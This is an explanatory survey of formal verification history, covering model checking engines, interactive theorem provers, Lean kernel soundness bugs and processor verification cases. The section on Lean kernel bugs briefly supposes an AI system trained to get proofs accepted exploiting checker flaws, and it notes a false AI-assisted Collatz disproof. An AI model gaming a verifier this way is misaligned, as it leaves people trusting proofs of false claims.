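SPIN also reduces the number of states it has to visit. Software processes usually run without a common clock, so the model includes every order in which their steps can occur. Suppose ten processes each take one step that affects only that process's own data. The steps can occur in 3,628,800 orders, which pass through 1,024 different states in total, but every order ends in the same state. If the requirement does not depend on what happens in between, the checker can follow one order and visit only 11 states.

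This technique is called partial-order reduction. Two steps are independent if they lead to the same state in either order and neither prevents the other. On the eight-state bus, "process 1 tries" and "process 2 tries" are independent when both processes are idle, because both orders lead to (T,T). They are not independent on the nine-state bus, because its state records which process tried first. Antti Valmari, Patrice Godefroid and Peled each devised rules for deciding which steps a checker can safely postpone, and SPIN uses Peled's. The reduction depends on the processes being loosely coupled, and it saves little if every step reads or writes the same shared variable.

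### Sets of states as diagrams

In the autumn of 1987, Kenneth McMillan, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, realised that a model checker could use a formula to describe a whole set of states instead of listing them. For example, the one-line formula "the first bit is 0" describes half the states of a hundred-bit memory, about 6 × 10^29 of them.

For this he needed a compact way to store such formulas, and Randal Bryant had published one in 1986. A binary decision diagram is like a flowchart. Each node tests one variable, with one arrow to follow for 0 and another for 1, and every path ends at "true" or "false". In Bryant's version, every path tests the variables in the same order. The program merges nodes that test the same variable and have the same destinations for 0 and for 1, and it removes any node whose two arrows lead to the same place. For a given order, each formula has exactly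 one diagram, so a program can check whether two sets are equal by comparing their diagrams.

The order in which a diagram tests its variables can greatly affect its size. For example, a diagram for the formula x = y, where x and y are n-bit numbers, needs three nodes for each pair of bits if it tests x₁, then y₁, then x₂, then y₂ and so on. One node tests the bit of x, and the other two test the bit of y, one for each value of the x bit. If the bits differ, the path goes to "false". If they agree, it goes on to the next pair, and the earlier bits no longer matter. With the two end nodes, the total is 3n + 2.

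If the diagram tests all the bits of x first, it can't compare anything until it reaches y, so it needs a separate path for every possible value of x. That takes 2^n − 1 nodes for x. The first bit of y then needs 2^n nodes, the second half as many, and so on down to 2 for the last, which adds 2^(n+1) − 2. With the two end nodes, the total is 3 × 2^n − 1.

| Bits in each number | Nodes, alternating order | Nodes, all of x first |
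|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 11 |
| 8 | 26 | 767 |
| 32 | 98 | 12,884,901,887 |

Finding a good order is hard, and for some formulas none exists. For example, the diagram for the middle output bit of a circuit that multiplies two n-bit numbers grows exponentially with n in every order. Decision diagrams therefore also work poorly for Dijkstra's multiplier, which was too big to test.

Symbolic model checking applies the fixpoint rule to diagrams. One diagram describes the current set of states, and a second describes the transitions, using one copy of the variables for the state before a step and another for the state after it. Combining the two gives the diagram for all the states that can enter the set in one step, however many there are. The checker repeats this until the diagram stops changing. McMillan implemented the method in a program named SMV.

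Clarke, McMillan and their colleagues reported in 1990 that they had checked examples with more than 10^20 states. At EMC's 100 states a second, that many would take some 30 billion years. Later refinements raised the number beyond 10^120. The number of states is only a limited guide to how hard a system is to check, because a regular system can have a vast number of states and a small diagram, while an irregular one with far fewer states can have a diagram that does not fit in memory. The difficulty also depends on the number of rounds. If the checker searches forward from 0 through the states of a 64-bit counter, each round adds a single new state, so it needs about 1.8 × 10^19 rounds even though the counter is very regular.

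### Simplifying the model and correcting the simplification

Chip designs suit all these methods because they already consist of logical equations, from which a program can generate an exact finite model. Sifakis pointed out in the Turing lecture that software is harder. Someone must first define precisely what statements in a language such as C mean, then reduce the program to a form a checker can handle.

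An abstraction merges states that differ only in details thought to be irrelevant. Clarke and colleagues set three conditions. The abstraction must start where the original starts, it must have a transition wherever the original has one between the corresponding states, and the facts mentioned in the requirement must be the same in all the states merged into one. Every run of the original then has a matching run in the abstraction, though the abstraction may have extra runs. So if a requirement about all runs holds in the abstraction, it also holds in the original.

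The eight-state bus model is an abstraction of the nine-state one, made by leaving out which process tried first. No run of the small model reaches (C,C), which proves safety for the large model without having to check the large model itself. The liveness requirement fails in the small model because of the loop (T,N), (T,T), (T,C). The large model cannot follow this loop, because from (T,N) it reaches (T,T)₁, where it has to give the bus to process 1. The loop is a spurious counterexample, meaning that it exists only because the abstraction left out information.

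Clarke and his colleagues used this kind of failure to refine the abstraction, in a method called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which generalised an earlier technique of Robert Kurshan's for circuits. The checker starts with a coarse abstraction. If the requirement holds there, it also holds for the original, and the checker stops. If not, the program tries to replay the counterexample on the original. If the replay succeeds, the error is real. If it fails, as it does here at (T,T)₁, the program splits the merged state that caused the failure and checks again. In the bus example, one split gives the nine-state model, in which the requirement holds. Several software checkers use this loop, including Microsoft's SLAM.

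The guarantee does not cover requirements that some run exists. Merging states can create a route back to (N,N) that the original lacks, so proving AG EF (N1 ∧ N2) on the abstraction would not prove it for the original. For programs with unlimited data, the refinements are also not guaranteed to end.

Symmetry offers another way to reduce the number of states. The simple bus treats its processes alike, so (T,N) and (N,T) are the same state with the names exchanged. If a requirement does not mention a particular process, the checker only needs to track how many processes are trying and whether one is using the bus. This leaves 5 states for two processes, and 41 instead of 11.5 million for twenty. The liveness requirement for process 1 names a process, so this merging is too coarse to check it.

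### Looking for a bug of a given length

A SAT solver is a program that decides whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Many solvers use a procedure from the early 1960s that sets one variable, derives the other values this forces, and goes back to try the opposite value when it reaches a contradiction. The problem is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time on some formulas. But from the mid-1990s, solvers improved so much on formulas from real designs that Clarke called the progress phenomenal.

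In 1999 Armin Biere, Clarke and two colleagues used a solver to look for counterexamples directly. Their method, bounded model checking, asks whether the model can violate the specification in a run of k steps. If I describes the initial states, R the transitions and B the states that violate a safety requirement, the formula is:

```
I(s0) ∧ R(s0,s1) ∧ R(s1,s2) ∧ … ∧ R(s(k−1),sk) ∧ B(sk)
```

A solution assigns a value to every bit at every moment, so it is the counterexample. For liveness, the formula requires that the last state have a transition back to an earlier one and that the good event never happen on the resulting loop. On the eight-state bus, the solver finds no such run with k = 1 or k = 2, but with k = 3 it returns (N,N), (T,N), (T,T), (T,C), with a transition from the last state back to the second. Each state needs two bits for each of the two processes, so the four states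 take 16 variables.

Real formulas are much larger. The Turing lecture gives an example from Biere with 9,510 latches (one-bit memory cells) and 9,499 inputs. The formula had four million variables and twelve million clauses, and the solver found the shortest bug, of length 37, in 69 seconds. The solver only has to find one bad run, whereas a decision diagram has to represent all the reachable states. By 2009 Clarke and his colleagues thought bounded checking was probably the most widely used model checking technique for hardware.

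If the solver finds nothing, this rules out only bugs of the lengths it tried. An engineer who stopped at k = 2 would have seen no fault in the bus. The search always becomes a proof at some length. For a simple safety or liveness requirement, that length is at most the model's diameter, the longest of the shortest paths between any two states. Every reachable state of the bus is within three steps of the start, so a search up to three steps that found no safety violations would prove there were none. But a 32-bit counter needs more than four billion steps to reach its last value. For a large circuit, even computing the diameter is usually impractical, and estimates are often too high to use.

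A SAT solver handles only true and false, so a 32-bit addition has to be broken into individual bits first. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver combines the same kind of search with procedures for arithmetic and other theories. For example, it can use arithmetic to show that no whole numbers satisfy "x > 3, y > 3 and x + y < 5", without trying values. This suits programs, whose conditions mostly involve numbers and arrays.

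### Proof without unrolling

A solver can also check whether a condition is an inductive invariant. It only has to check that the condition holds at the start and that any single step preserves it, so each question involves at most two moments instead of thirty-seven. As in Hoare's proofs, someone may first have to find a stronger condition.

IC3, which Aaron Bradley published in 2011, uses the solver to find the stronger condition. The algorithm keeps a series of sets. The first holds the initial states, and each later set includes at least all the states reachable within one more step. The algorithm checks whether any state in the last set can step into a violation. If one can, it works backwards through the series to try to show that the model cannot reach that state within the given number of steps. If it succeeds, it removes the state and as many similar states as the same argument excludes.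 When two neighbouring sets become equal, no step leads out of the set, so it is an inductive invariant.

The counter that starts at 0, adds 2 at each step and returns to 0 after 4 shows how this works. Suppose it has three bits, so it can hold any number from 0 to 7, and sums above 7 wrap round. The specification is that it never shows 5. The solver finds that 3 would lead to 5, so 3, or 011 in binary, is a dangerous state. IC3 tries to drop parts of this description and finds that the last bit alone is enough, because the counter starts with that bit at 0 and neither adding 2 nor returning to 0 changes it. IC3 therefore removes all the odd numbers at once, and "the last bit is 0" is an inductive invariant that excludes 5. This invariant is weaker than the condition a person would probably write, "the counter shows 0, 2 or 4", because it also allows 6, but it is enough for the proof.

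This success depends on the generalisation. If the algorithm could remove only one state at a time, it would again be listing the model's states, and inefficiently. It works well when a fairly short condition separates the reachable states from the bad ones, but can run for days when there is no such condition. A separate solver can also check the invariant in a few queries, so nobody has to trust the program that found it.

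### Choosing an engine

The methods answer the same question, but suit different designs and fail in different ways.

| Engine | Where to try it first | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| State-by-state search, as in SPIN | Protocols and loosely coupled processes, with up to about a million stored states | The program fills the memory before the search ends |
| Decision diagrams, as in SMV | Control circuits with a regular structure | A diagram suddenly grows too large to store |
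| Abstraction refinement | Programs in which most of the data is irrelevant | One spurious counterexample follows another |
| Bounded checking | Large circuits that probably still contain bugs | The search finds nothing, but the bound is too short |
| IC3 | Invariants of circuits that are probably correct | The algorithm keeps removing states and runs out of time |

A spurious counterexample is the easiest of these to recognise, since it cannot be reproduced on the original design. A timeout is less informative because it depends on the variable order, the solver and the machine as much as on the design, and a small change to any of them may produce an answer within minutes. However long the program ran, a timeout is not evidence that the design is correct. A bounded search that finds no violation is the most misleading result because it looks like success, so any report of it should also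 give the bound.

Bounded checking is usually the sensible first choice early in a project, when most designs still contain errors. A proof engine becomes worth running once the bugs that appear within a few steps are gone. Verifiers often run several engines in parallel on the same question because it is hard to predict which will finish.

These engines cannot prove that the bus is safe for every number of processes by checking two, then three, then twenty, because each result applies only to a bus of that size. For some families of designs, a finite search is enough because researchers have first proved that if a requirement holds up to a certain fixed size, it holds for every larger one.

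## Proving what cannot be enumerated: interactive theorem provers

Verifiers usually use induction to prove a claim about designs of every size, such as the safety of a bus with any number of processes. They prove the claim for the smallest design, then prove that if it holds for one size, it also holds for the next. Induction also works for data without a size limit. To prove that a program sorts every list correctly, verifiers show that the program sorts the empty list and that, if it sorts all lists of some length, it also sorts all lists with one more item.

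### One proof for every width

A ripple-carry adder is a circuit that adds two binary numbers the way people add on paper, column by column from the right. Each column has an identical cell. The cell takes one bit from each number, x and y, and a carry c from the column to its right. It produces a sum bit s and a carry c′ for the column to its left, so that:

```
s + 2c′ = x + y + c
```

Three input bits have eight combinations, so eight cases are enough to check the cell. To add 3 and 1, or 11 and 01 in binary, the right-hand cell adds 1 + 1 and outputs 0 with a carry of 1. The left-hand cell adds 1 + 0 plus that carry and also outputs 0 with a carry of 1. The result is 00 with a final carry worth 4.

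Let X(n) and Y(n) be the numbers formed by the lowest n bits of the two inputs, and S(n) the number formed by the lowest n sum bits. The carry into the first cell is c(0), and the carry out of the nth is c(n). The adder is correct if, for every n:

```
S(n) + 2^n c(n) = X(n) + Y(n) + c(0)
```

With no cells, the three numbers are 0 and the equation reduces to c(0) = c(0). Now suppose the equation holds for n cells, and add another cell, whose bits x, y and s are each worth 2^n:

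```
S(n+1) + 2^(n+1) c(n+1)
  = S(n) + 2^n (s + 2c(n+1))
  = S(n) + 2^n (x + y + c(n))             the equation for one cell
  = X(n) + Y(n) + c(0) + 2^n x + 2^n y    the assumption for n cells
  = X(n+1) + Y(n+1) + c(0)
```

The induction proves the adder correct at every width. For a single width, such as 64 bits, a decision diagram that tests the bits of the two numbers in alternating order can cover every input without anyone having to devise a proof. But a designer who moves to 128 bits has to run the check again. The induction relies on the circuit being a chain of identical cells. Faster adders compute carries in other ways, so they need a new proof, while the diagram method works on them unchanged.

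No program can decide every claim about adding and multiplying whole numbers. For harder theorems, a person usually has to supply the main idea.

### Theorems as a protected type

Most people who tried to prove theorems by computer in the 1950s and 1960s wanted the machine to do everything. Harrison, Urban and Wiedijk, in *History of Interactive Theorem Proving*, suggest that researchers turned to interaction mainly because progress on automatic provers was levelling off after an initial burst. Robin Milner, a British computer scientist, had written an automatic prover in Swansea and found it very hard to do anything interesting with it. At Stanford in 1971 and 1972, he and three colleagues built a proof checker instead. They named it LCF after its logic, the Logic of Computable Functions. It had two serious defects. Stored proofs quickly filled the computer's memory, and users could not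 add to its fixed set of commands.

Milner then moved to Edinburgh, where his group built a second LCF. *50 years of proof assistants* (Paulson, 2025) dates its announcement to 1975. Users could now write their own proof procedures in ML, a programming language the group had invented for the purpose. This created a new danger, because a mistake in a procedure might lead the system to accept a false statement as a theorem.

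Milner prevented this with an abstract type, a kind of data that programs can create only through a fixed set of operations. In Edinburgh LCF, theorems had such a type, and the operations were the logic's axioms and inference rules. The code for these rules was called the proof kernel. A program could read a theorem and take it apart, but the ML language rejected any attempt to make one another way.

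A short derivation about the oven uses three rules. Assumptions are written to the left of ⊢ and the conclusion to the right. ASSUME returns the theorem that a statement follows from itself. MP, short for modus ponens, takes a theorem "p → q" and a theorem "p" and returns "q", keeping the assumptions of both. DISCH moves an assumption into the conclusion. Suppose the kernel has already accepted statement A, "if the door is open, the power is cut", and statement B, "if the power is cut, the heater is off".

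```
A   ⊢ open → cut
B   ⊢ cut → off

1   open ⊢ open        ASSUME open
2   open ⊢ cut         MP A 1
3   open ⊢ off         MP B 2
4   ⊢ open → off       DISCH open 3
```

A user who often needs this pattern can write an ML function that runs the four steps on any two theorems of the right form. If a programming mistake makes the function apply MP to B and line 1, the rule compares "cut" with "open", finds that they differ and stops with an error. If the kernel is correct, a faulty function can waste time or return a valid theorem other than the one intended, but it cannot return a false one.

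People usually work in the other direction, from the goal back to what they already know. In LCF they do this with tactics, functions that replace a goal with simpler ones. For the adder, an induction tactic would replace the goal "correct for every n" with two goals, one for no cells and one for an extra cell. The tactic also returns a second function, which should later combine the theorems proved for the simpler goals into a proof of the original. Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel (2019) stress in *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* that even tactics lie outside the kernel. If the simpler goals were not enough to prove the original, the second function fails and produces no theorem. Proof procedures are harder to write this way, because every shortcut has to end in kernel steps.

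The design also solved the memory problem. The type guarantees that a theorem was derived using the rules, so the system needs to store only its statement, not its proof. Mike Gordon, one of Milner's assistants, compared this to proving something on a blackboard and rubbing out the early steps to make room for more.

### What each family of provers chose

Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn had taken the opposite approach to storage a few years earlier. In Automath, which he developed in Eindhoven in 1967 and 1968, a proof is an object that the system keeps. A proof of "p → q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. In the notation of the modern prover Lean, the oven derivation becomes a single expression, where a and b are proofs of the theorems A and B:

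```
fun h => b (a h)
```

Given a proof h that the door is open, the function a returns a proof that the power is cut, and the function b turns that into a proof that the heater is off. The machine checks the whole proof by checking that each function receives an argument of the right type, much as a compiler checks that a program doesn't pass text where a number belongs.

The Automath project effectively ended when de Bruijn retired in 1984. That year Gérard Huet and Thierry Coquand, at the French institute INRIA, began writing the system that became Coq, now called Rocq. Coq kept proofs as objects and gained LCF-style tactics in 1989. Paulson notes that Rocq and Lean use essentially the same logic.

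In the early 1980s Gordon adapted LCF for hardware verification by replacing Milner's logic with higher-order logic, in which a variable can stand for a function. This suits circuits because the signal on a wire is a function from time to values. According to Paulson and colleagues, more than 80 projects were using the resulting system, HOL, by 1991. Paulson began Isabelle, another descendant of LCF, in 1986 as a framework for many logics, but most of its users chose a version of Gordon's logic.

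HOL's users also became strict about definitions, building each new concept from existing ones instead of stating axioms about it. The philosopher Bertrand Russell had compared the advantages of asserting axioms to those of theft over honest toil. HOL's users avoid new axioms because a careless one can contradict the others and make everything provable.

Robert Boyer and J Moore, in the United States, wanted the machine to do more of the work. Their prover, Nqthm, used a logic close to the programming language Lisp, with no types and no "for all" or "there exists" inside a statement. According to the University of Cambridge's *The History of the HOL System*, the user states a theorem, and the prover tries to simplify it and find an induction without help. This attempt usually fails, and the user then reads the log, which is in English, to learn whether the theorem is wrong or the prover needs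 another lemma.

An adder could cause such a failure. Suppose the user defines a function that adds the lowest bits of two numbers and passes the carry to a smaller adder for the remaining bits, then tries to prove it correct when the first carry is 0. The induction gets stuck because the smaller adder may receive a carry of 1, and the induction hypothesis covers only 0. The missing lemma is that the adder is correct for either carry. As with Hoare's loop invariants, the induction works only for the stronger statement. Nqthm's successor, ACL2, works in a similar way on a large part of Common Lisp, and its developers wrote almost all of it in that language.

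PVS, from SRI International, combines higher-order logic with a richer system of types. A type can depend on a value, as in "a number with n bits", or exclude values, as in "a number other than 0". If a designer gives a divisor the second type, PVS requires a proof wherever the program divides. This requirement would expose the case y = 0, in which Hoare's division program runs forever. PVS also uses decision procedures, which are programs that settle every question of a limited kind, such as questions in arithmetic without multiplication of variables.

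| Provers | What statements can express | What the machine does alone | What users must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocq, Lean | Most of mathematics, with types that depend on values | Whatever tactics the user or a library supplies | A type checker with built-in rules for new data types |
| HOL, Isabelle/HOL | Most of mathematics, but types cannot depend on values | Simplification and proof search | A kernel of inference rules, and the ML system that protects it |
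| ACL2 | Mainly facts about Lisp functions | Often a whole proof, once it has the right lemmas | Most of the prover |
| PVS | Higher-order logic, with types that depend on values | Arithmetic and other decidable questions | The prover and its decision procedures |

An error in ACL2's simplifier or in a PVS decision procedure can produce a false theorem. In the other two families, a similar error outside the kernel usually makes a proof fail instead. For someone verifying an ordinary circuit or program, the extra automation may be worth the larger amount of trusted code, particularly if they wouldn't have time to finish the proof without it.

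### The objection of 1979

In May 1979, while Milner's group was finishing its manual, the American computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that formal verification would never do for programs what proof does for mathematics. They held that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by explaining its proof to one another and testing it against their intuition, and that proofs about programs are too long and dull for this social process. In a passage quoted in *Nice counterpoint to De Millo Lipton* (2009), they wrote that verifying even a puny program could take dozens of pages without "a spark of wit", and that nobody would sketch the result on a paper napkin for a colleague. They also argued that verification is hard to justify and manage because real programs keep changing and have complicated specifications.

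Dijkstra called the article "a very obnoxious paper" (quoted in Yodaiken, 2008, *Dijkstra versus Perlis*). Others were relieved. Allan Pomerantz, a manager at a company in Philadelphia, wrote in his *Letter to the Editor* that it was the first article he had enjoyed since joining the journal's publisher in 1973. He valued its explanation of why he should not look for proofs of his programs. Lamport also wrote a *Letter to the Editor*, and in a later note on it he credited the article with excellent observations but accused it of offering a false choice between sensible engineering that ignored verification and a hopelessly unrealistic version of verification. He conceded that this version had quite a few supporters. Forty years after the article appeared, Lipton (2019) reported in *A polemical overreach* that a colleague of the editor Harry Lewis wanted it kept out of a collection of classic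 papers.

The limitations of the tools may be enough to explain why program verification declined for a time, though some people credit the article with killing it. Paulson recalls that in 1985 his own version of LCF had no negative numbers or decimal notation, so a user could not write 2 + 2 = 4, and that other computer scientists regarded the field as a joke.

The article's main argument assumes that a person has to read a proof before anyone can rely on it. With a proof kernel, people can instead scrutinize one fairly small program that checks every proof. Thousands of users also run the kernel every day. A verification that nobody would sketch for a colleague can still be reliable if the kernel has accepted it and enough competent people have examined the kernel.

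The social process of checking proofs has limits even in mathematics. In 1998 Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. His proof had 300 pages of text and 40,000 lines of code. Adams (2016) notes that the referees found no error but did not fully endorse it. Hales and his colleagues completed a formal proof in 2014, using HOL Light (a version of HOL with a simpler core) and Isabelle. The 1979 article was right about the length of such proofs, since this one ran to 500,000 lines, but the software checked all of it, which the referees had not managed with the original proof.

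A kernel still cannot check whether a theorem means what its author intended. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) gives the example of a prover in which the definition of integer multiplication is wrong. The kernel would accept valid proofs about the wrong operation, so someone has to read the definitions. The Kepler conjecture is short and famous, so many mathematicians can check that its formal statement is right. But the specification of a large program may be long, and perhaps only a handful of people will ever study it. The 1979 objection still largely applies to such specifications, even when a machine has checked the proof.

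Readable proofs can help with this. In a mailing-list discussion with the Isabelle developer Makarius Wenzel, Paulson argued that mathematicians should be able to inspect a formal proof by eye, as a complement to kernels and checkers. Isabelle's proof language, Isar, serves this purpose. Wenzel took inspiration for it from Mizar, a Polish system whose designers had been trying since 1973 to make formal proofs resemble mathematical prose.

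### When the kernel is wrong

A kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. The serious ones let it accept a proof of False, the statement that is never true. Any other statement can then be proved, because anything follows from a contradiction. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a large collaborative algebra project that used Lean, described such bugs as rare but not unknown.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that relied on a bug in Lean's kernel. He had produced it with AI assistance. The conjecture says that you will eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False and reported it. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers' account,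 which says they published a fix within an hour.

Users who wanted more assurance could run nanoda, an independent version of the kernel written in the programming language Rust. Nanoda did not have the same bug, but it had another one. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that a single proof could exploit both bugs. Kumar's proof did, so it passed both checkers.

The fault was in the code for inductive types, such as lists and trees, which users define by listing the ways to build their members. Lean's kernel handles these types directly. HOL systems construct them from simpler notions, using programs outside the kernel that reduce every step to the basic rules. Harrison and colleagues had already warned that building such definitions into the logic is intricate and error-prone. Paulson complains about this design in the title of his Machine Logic blog post on the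 bug, *Why is it all in the kernel?* He has spent decades on a rival system, Isabelle, and acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs there too. Still, the location of this bug supports the case for a smaller kernel.

In September, Lean's developers blocked three more ways to prove False, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found using the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes all three in enough detail to show when a second checker helps.

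One bug involved the kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal by definition. The test can miss equal pairs, so it may confirm that a equals b and that b equals c without confirming that a equals c. But the kernel stored all three in one group, so its result for a and c depended on which pairs it had already tested. A carefully built proof could exploit this. Nanoda caught the resulting false proofs.

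Another bug was in Lean's runtime, the code that runs Lean programs. The runtime counts the references to each piece of data with a 32-bit counter, which could wrap round to zero. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could use this to corrupt data inside the kernel. The bug did not affect kernels that ran without Lean's runtime. The remaining bug was a missing check on whether an expression was a proposition, and nanoda also accepted the false proof. The developers believed that a third checker, lean4lean, did not have that bug.

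So a second checker is useful, but people cannot multiply the two probabilities of error as they could if the checkers were statistically independent. Two programmers who implement the same logic may misunderstand the same difficult rule. An attacker can also look for a different weakness in each program and combine the two weaknesses.

Re-checking a proof independently requires a record of it. Lean makes this easy because it stores proofs as objects and can export them. An LCF-style prover normally discards the proof steps, which made Milner's system practical but makes independent checking harder. Makarius proposed exporting Isabelle proofs to a separately written checker, but noted that this would require some changes to Isabelle.

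A formal proof must also be checked against the theorem it is meant to prove. *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026), a number theory paper, uses a tool called Comparator for this. The paper's theorem statements are kept in a separate file, without proofs. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, confirms that its statements match the file and that it uses no unexpected axioms, then passes it to Lean's kernel and to nanoda. In a test, a constant in the file was changed from 0.0005811 to 0.0005812, and Comparator rejected the proof.

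To save time, Lean users can bypass the kernel with a command that compiles a calculation, runs it and accepts the answer. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) describes a computer search that used this command and needed about 478,000 processor-hours. A reader then has to trust Lean's compiler, a C compiler and an arithmetic library as well as the kernel. The paper also reports that Lean did not check whether a compiled program matched the current definitions, and that an outdated version of a small test program produced a proof of False. It therefore gives a second proof, in which the kernel evaluates every check.

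In another mailing-list discussion, with Schmalz and others, Paulson wrote that he had never seen a soundness bug in a prover spoil a piece of work, though unrealistic models, incorrect axioms and irrelevant theorems had spoiled many. The September bugs fit that pattern, since they all needed deliberately constructed input. An engineer who wants to know whether an adder works is unlikely to trigger one. The risk is greater for someone who accepts proofs from strangers, or from an AI system trained to get proofs accepted.

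## Verifying a processor before it is manufactured

Chip makers adopted formal methods before most software companies, partly because mistakes in chips cost more. A software company can send its customers a corrected program, but a chip maker has to manufacture new chips to fix a wiring fault. Clarke and Kurshan wrote in *Computer-aided verification* (1996) that correcting an error while the design is still a computer model can be ten times cheaper than correcting it later.

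Circuits also suit formal methods because much of a chip consists of one small part repeated many times, like the cells of an adder, and engineers can generate an exact finite model directly from the design. Clarke and colleagues think this is probably why model checking succeeded so quickly in hardware. Processor makers also have a specification already, since a manual describes what each instruction should do.

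Engineers usually test a chip before manufacture by simulating it with a program that calculates the value of every signal in the circuit, one clock cycle after another. This is very slow. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues (2009) reported in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation* that a simulation of the whole Core i7 ran at two or three cycles a second. The finished chip ran at 2.66 billion cycles a second, so simulating one second of its operation would take one computer 28 to 42 years. Before manufacture, a large server farm simulated no more than a few minutes of the chip's running time in total. A single instruction that takes two 80-bit numbers has 2^160 possible pairs of inputs, far too many to simulate.

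### Two early processors

*FM8501* (Hunt, 1985) described the first microprocessor verified down to its logic gates. The processor had a 16-bit word and eight registers, which are small stores for the numbers it was working on. Hunt used the Boyer–Moore prover, Nqthm, and wrote two descriptions of the machine, one giving the effect of each instruction and the other the behaviour of the gates. Each was a function that computes the machine's next state.

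Proofs of this kind usually come down to an equation like this:

```
view(run(g, k)) = step(view(g))
```

Here g is the state of every memory cell in the circuit, and k is the number of clock cycles the next instruction takes. The function "run" advances the circuit by k cycles, "view" picks out the registers and memory that a programmer can see, and "step" carries out one instruction as the manual describes it. If an instruction adds 2 and 3, the circuit may need several cycles, but afterwards the correct register must contain 5. If the equation holds for every state in which an instruction can begin, then by induction it holds for programs of any length.

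The FM8501 met its specification, but the specification lacked features the next user needed. When Moore designed an assembler for it, he asked for 32-bit words and for extra bits in each instruction, so that programmers could control the flags that record facts about a result, such as whether it was zero. Hunt's FM8502 had both and became the base of a stack of verified software that included an assembler, a small compiler and a program that wins at Nim. A later processor in the series, the FM9001, was manufactured, and tests on the chip agreed with the formal specification.

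The British VIPER processor led to a dispute about what its makers had proved. The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a government laboratory, designed VIPER in the 1980s for safety-critical equipment, and its promoters advertised it as formally proved. Avra Cohn at Cambridge did the main proofs in HOL, Gordon's prover for hardware. She related VIPER's top-level specification to more detailed descriptions of the design, but her proofs stopped above the level of the gates, and she warned readers not to take "verified" to mean more than that. In 1991 Charter Technologies, a company that had licensed the technology, sued the Ministry of Defence over the claims, but it went into liquidation before the case came to court, so no judge ruled on them. Cohn's caution seems right, because a proof that connects two descriptions of a design does not cover a third, more detailed one, which was closer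 to what customers were buying.

### Caches that disagree

Model checkers entered the industry through a different problem. In a computer with several processors, each one keeps copies of recently used data in a fast memory of its own, called a cache. If one processor changes its copy, the others must not go on using the old value. A cache coherence protocol is the set of messages that prevents this. For two caches, part of the requirement might read:

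```
G ¬(write1 ∧ (read2 ∨ write2))
```

Cache 1 must never have permission to change an item while cache 2 has permission to read or change it. Suppose both caches hold a copy for reading, and both request permission to write at the same moment. Each should discard its copy when the other's request arrives. If the protocol lets a cache start writing while the other's request is still on its way, both will write. Engineers can easily miss this case because it occurs only when the two requests cross in transit.

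In *Parameterized Verification of the FLASH Cache Coherence Protocol by Compositional Model Checking*, McMillan called cache coherence perhaps the earliest commercial application of model checking. The best-known case is Futurebus+, a bus standard of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). *Formal Methods: State of the Art and Future Directions* (Clarke, Wing and colleagues, 1996) describes how Clarke and his students modeled its cache coherence protocol in 1992 for SMV, a model checker based on decision diagrams. They found several previously unnoticed errors and potential errors in the protocol, which had been in development since 1988 but had been checked only informally. This appears to have been the first time an automatic verifier found errors in an IEEE standard.

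In the same year David Dill's group at Stanford used its own checker, Murphi, on another IEEE protocol, the Scalable Coherent Interface. Engineers had already discussed, simulated and even built this protocol. The group based its model on the C code that defines the standard, to avoid mistakes in translation. It could check only small systems because the number of states grew so fast, but it still found errors, from uninitialised variables to subtle mistakes in the logic. McMillan's later proof for FLASH, a Stanford multiprocessor, covered any number of processors. He used a version of SMV in which a person divides the proof into parts that the model checker can finish.

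Model checkers could also find faults in finished chips. Masahiro Fujita of Fujitsu described one case in Clarke and Kurshan's article. In field tests, a communications chip with about 111,000 gates worked for several seconds after being switched on, then began to duplicate some data and lose other data. Reproducing the fault by simulation would have taken hundreds of millions of cycles. Fujita's colleague Ben Chen could not check the whole chip with SMV, so he checked its main components one at a time, starting with the buffer that everyone suspected, and found them all correct. He then modelled only the connections between them, with the data paths as narrow as possible, and SMV found the error in less than half an hour. A circuit that recycled memory addresses could put the same address in the buffer twice, so that one piece of data overwrote another. The counterexample was just over 50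 cycles long. The error took seconds to appear on the real chip because its data paths were wider and its inputs more random.

### The Pentium's division table

In 1994 users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor gave wrong answers to some divisions. In the most famous example, it divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and returned 1.333739 instead of 1.333820. Clarke and Kurshan wrote that some people estimated that the error cost $500 million.

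The Pentium used SRT division, which resembles long division in base 4. At each step the processor looks up the next digit q of the answer in a table, then replaces the remainder r with 4r − qd, where d is the divisor. The digits run from −2 to 2. A negative digit can correct an earlier one that was slightly too high, so the processor can look up each digit using only the first few bits of the remainder and the divisor.

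There is a limit to how much later digits can correct. Together they can contribute at most 2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 and so on, which adds up to 2/3. The method therefore works only if the remainder always stays between −2d/3 and 2d/3. This is its invariant, and each table entry has to preserve it. For positive remainders the rules are:

| Digit | Preserves the invariant if 4r is between |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 2d/3 |
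| 1 | d/3 and 5d/3 |
| 2 | 4d/3 and 8d/3 |

Suppose 4r is 2.5d. The right digit is 2, which leaves a remainder of 0.5d. If the table gives 0 instead, the remainder is 2.5d, far outside the limit. At the next step it becomes 10d, and even the largest digit reduces that only to 8d. The remainder keeps growing, so no later digit can correct the answer.

According to Intel, the script that the designers used to put the table into the hardware was faulty and left out a few values. Clarke and Kurshan thought the table's design was probably correct. Random tests seldom found the fault because few divisions reached the missing entries.

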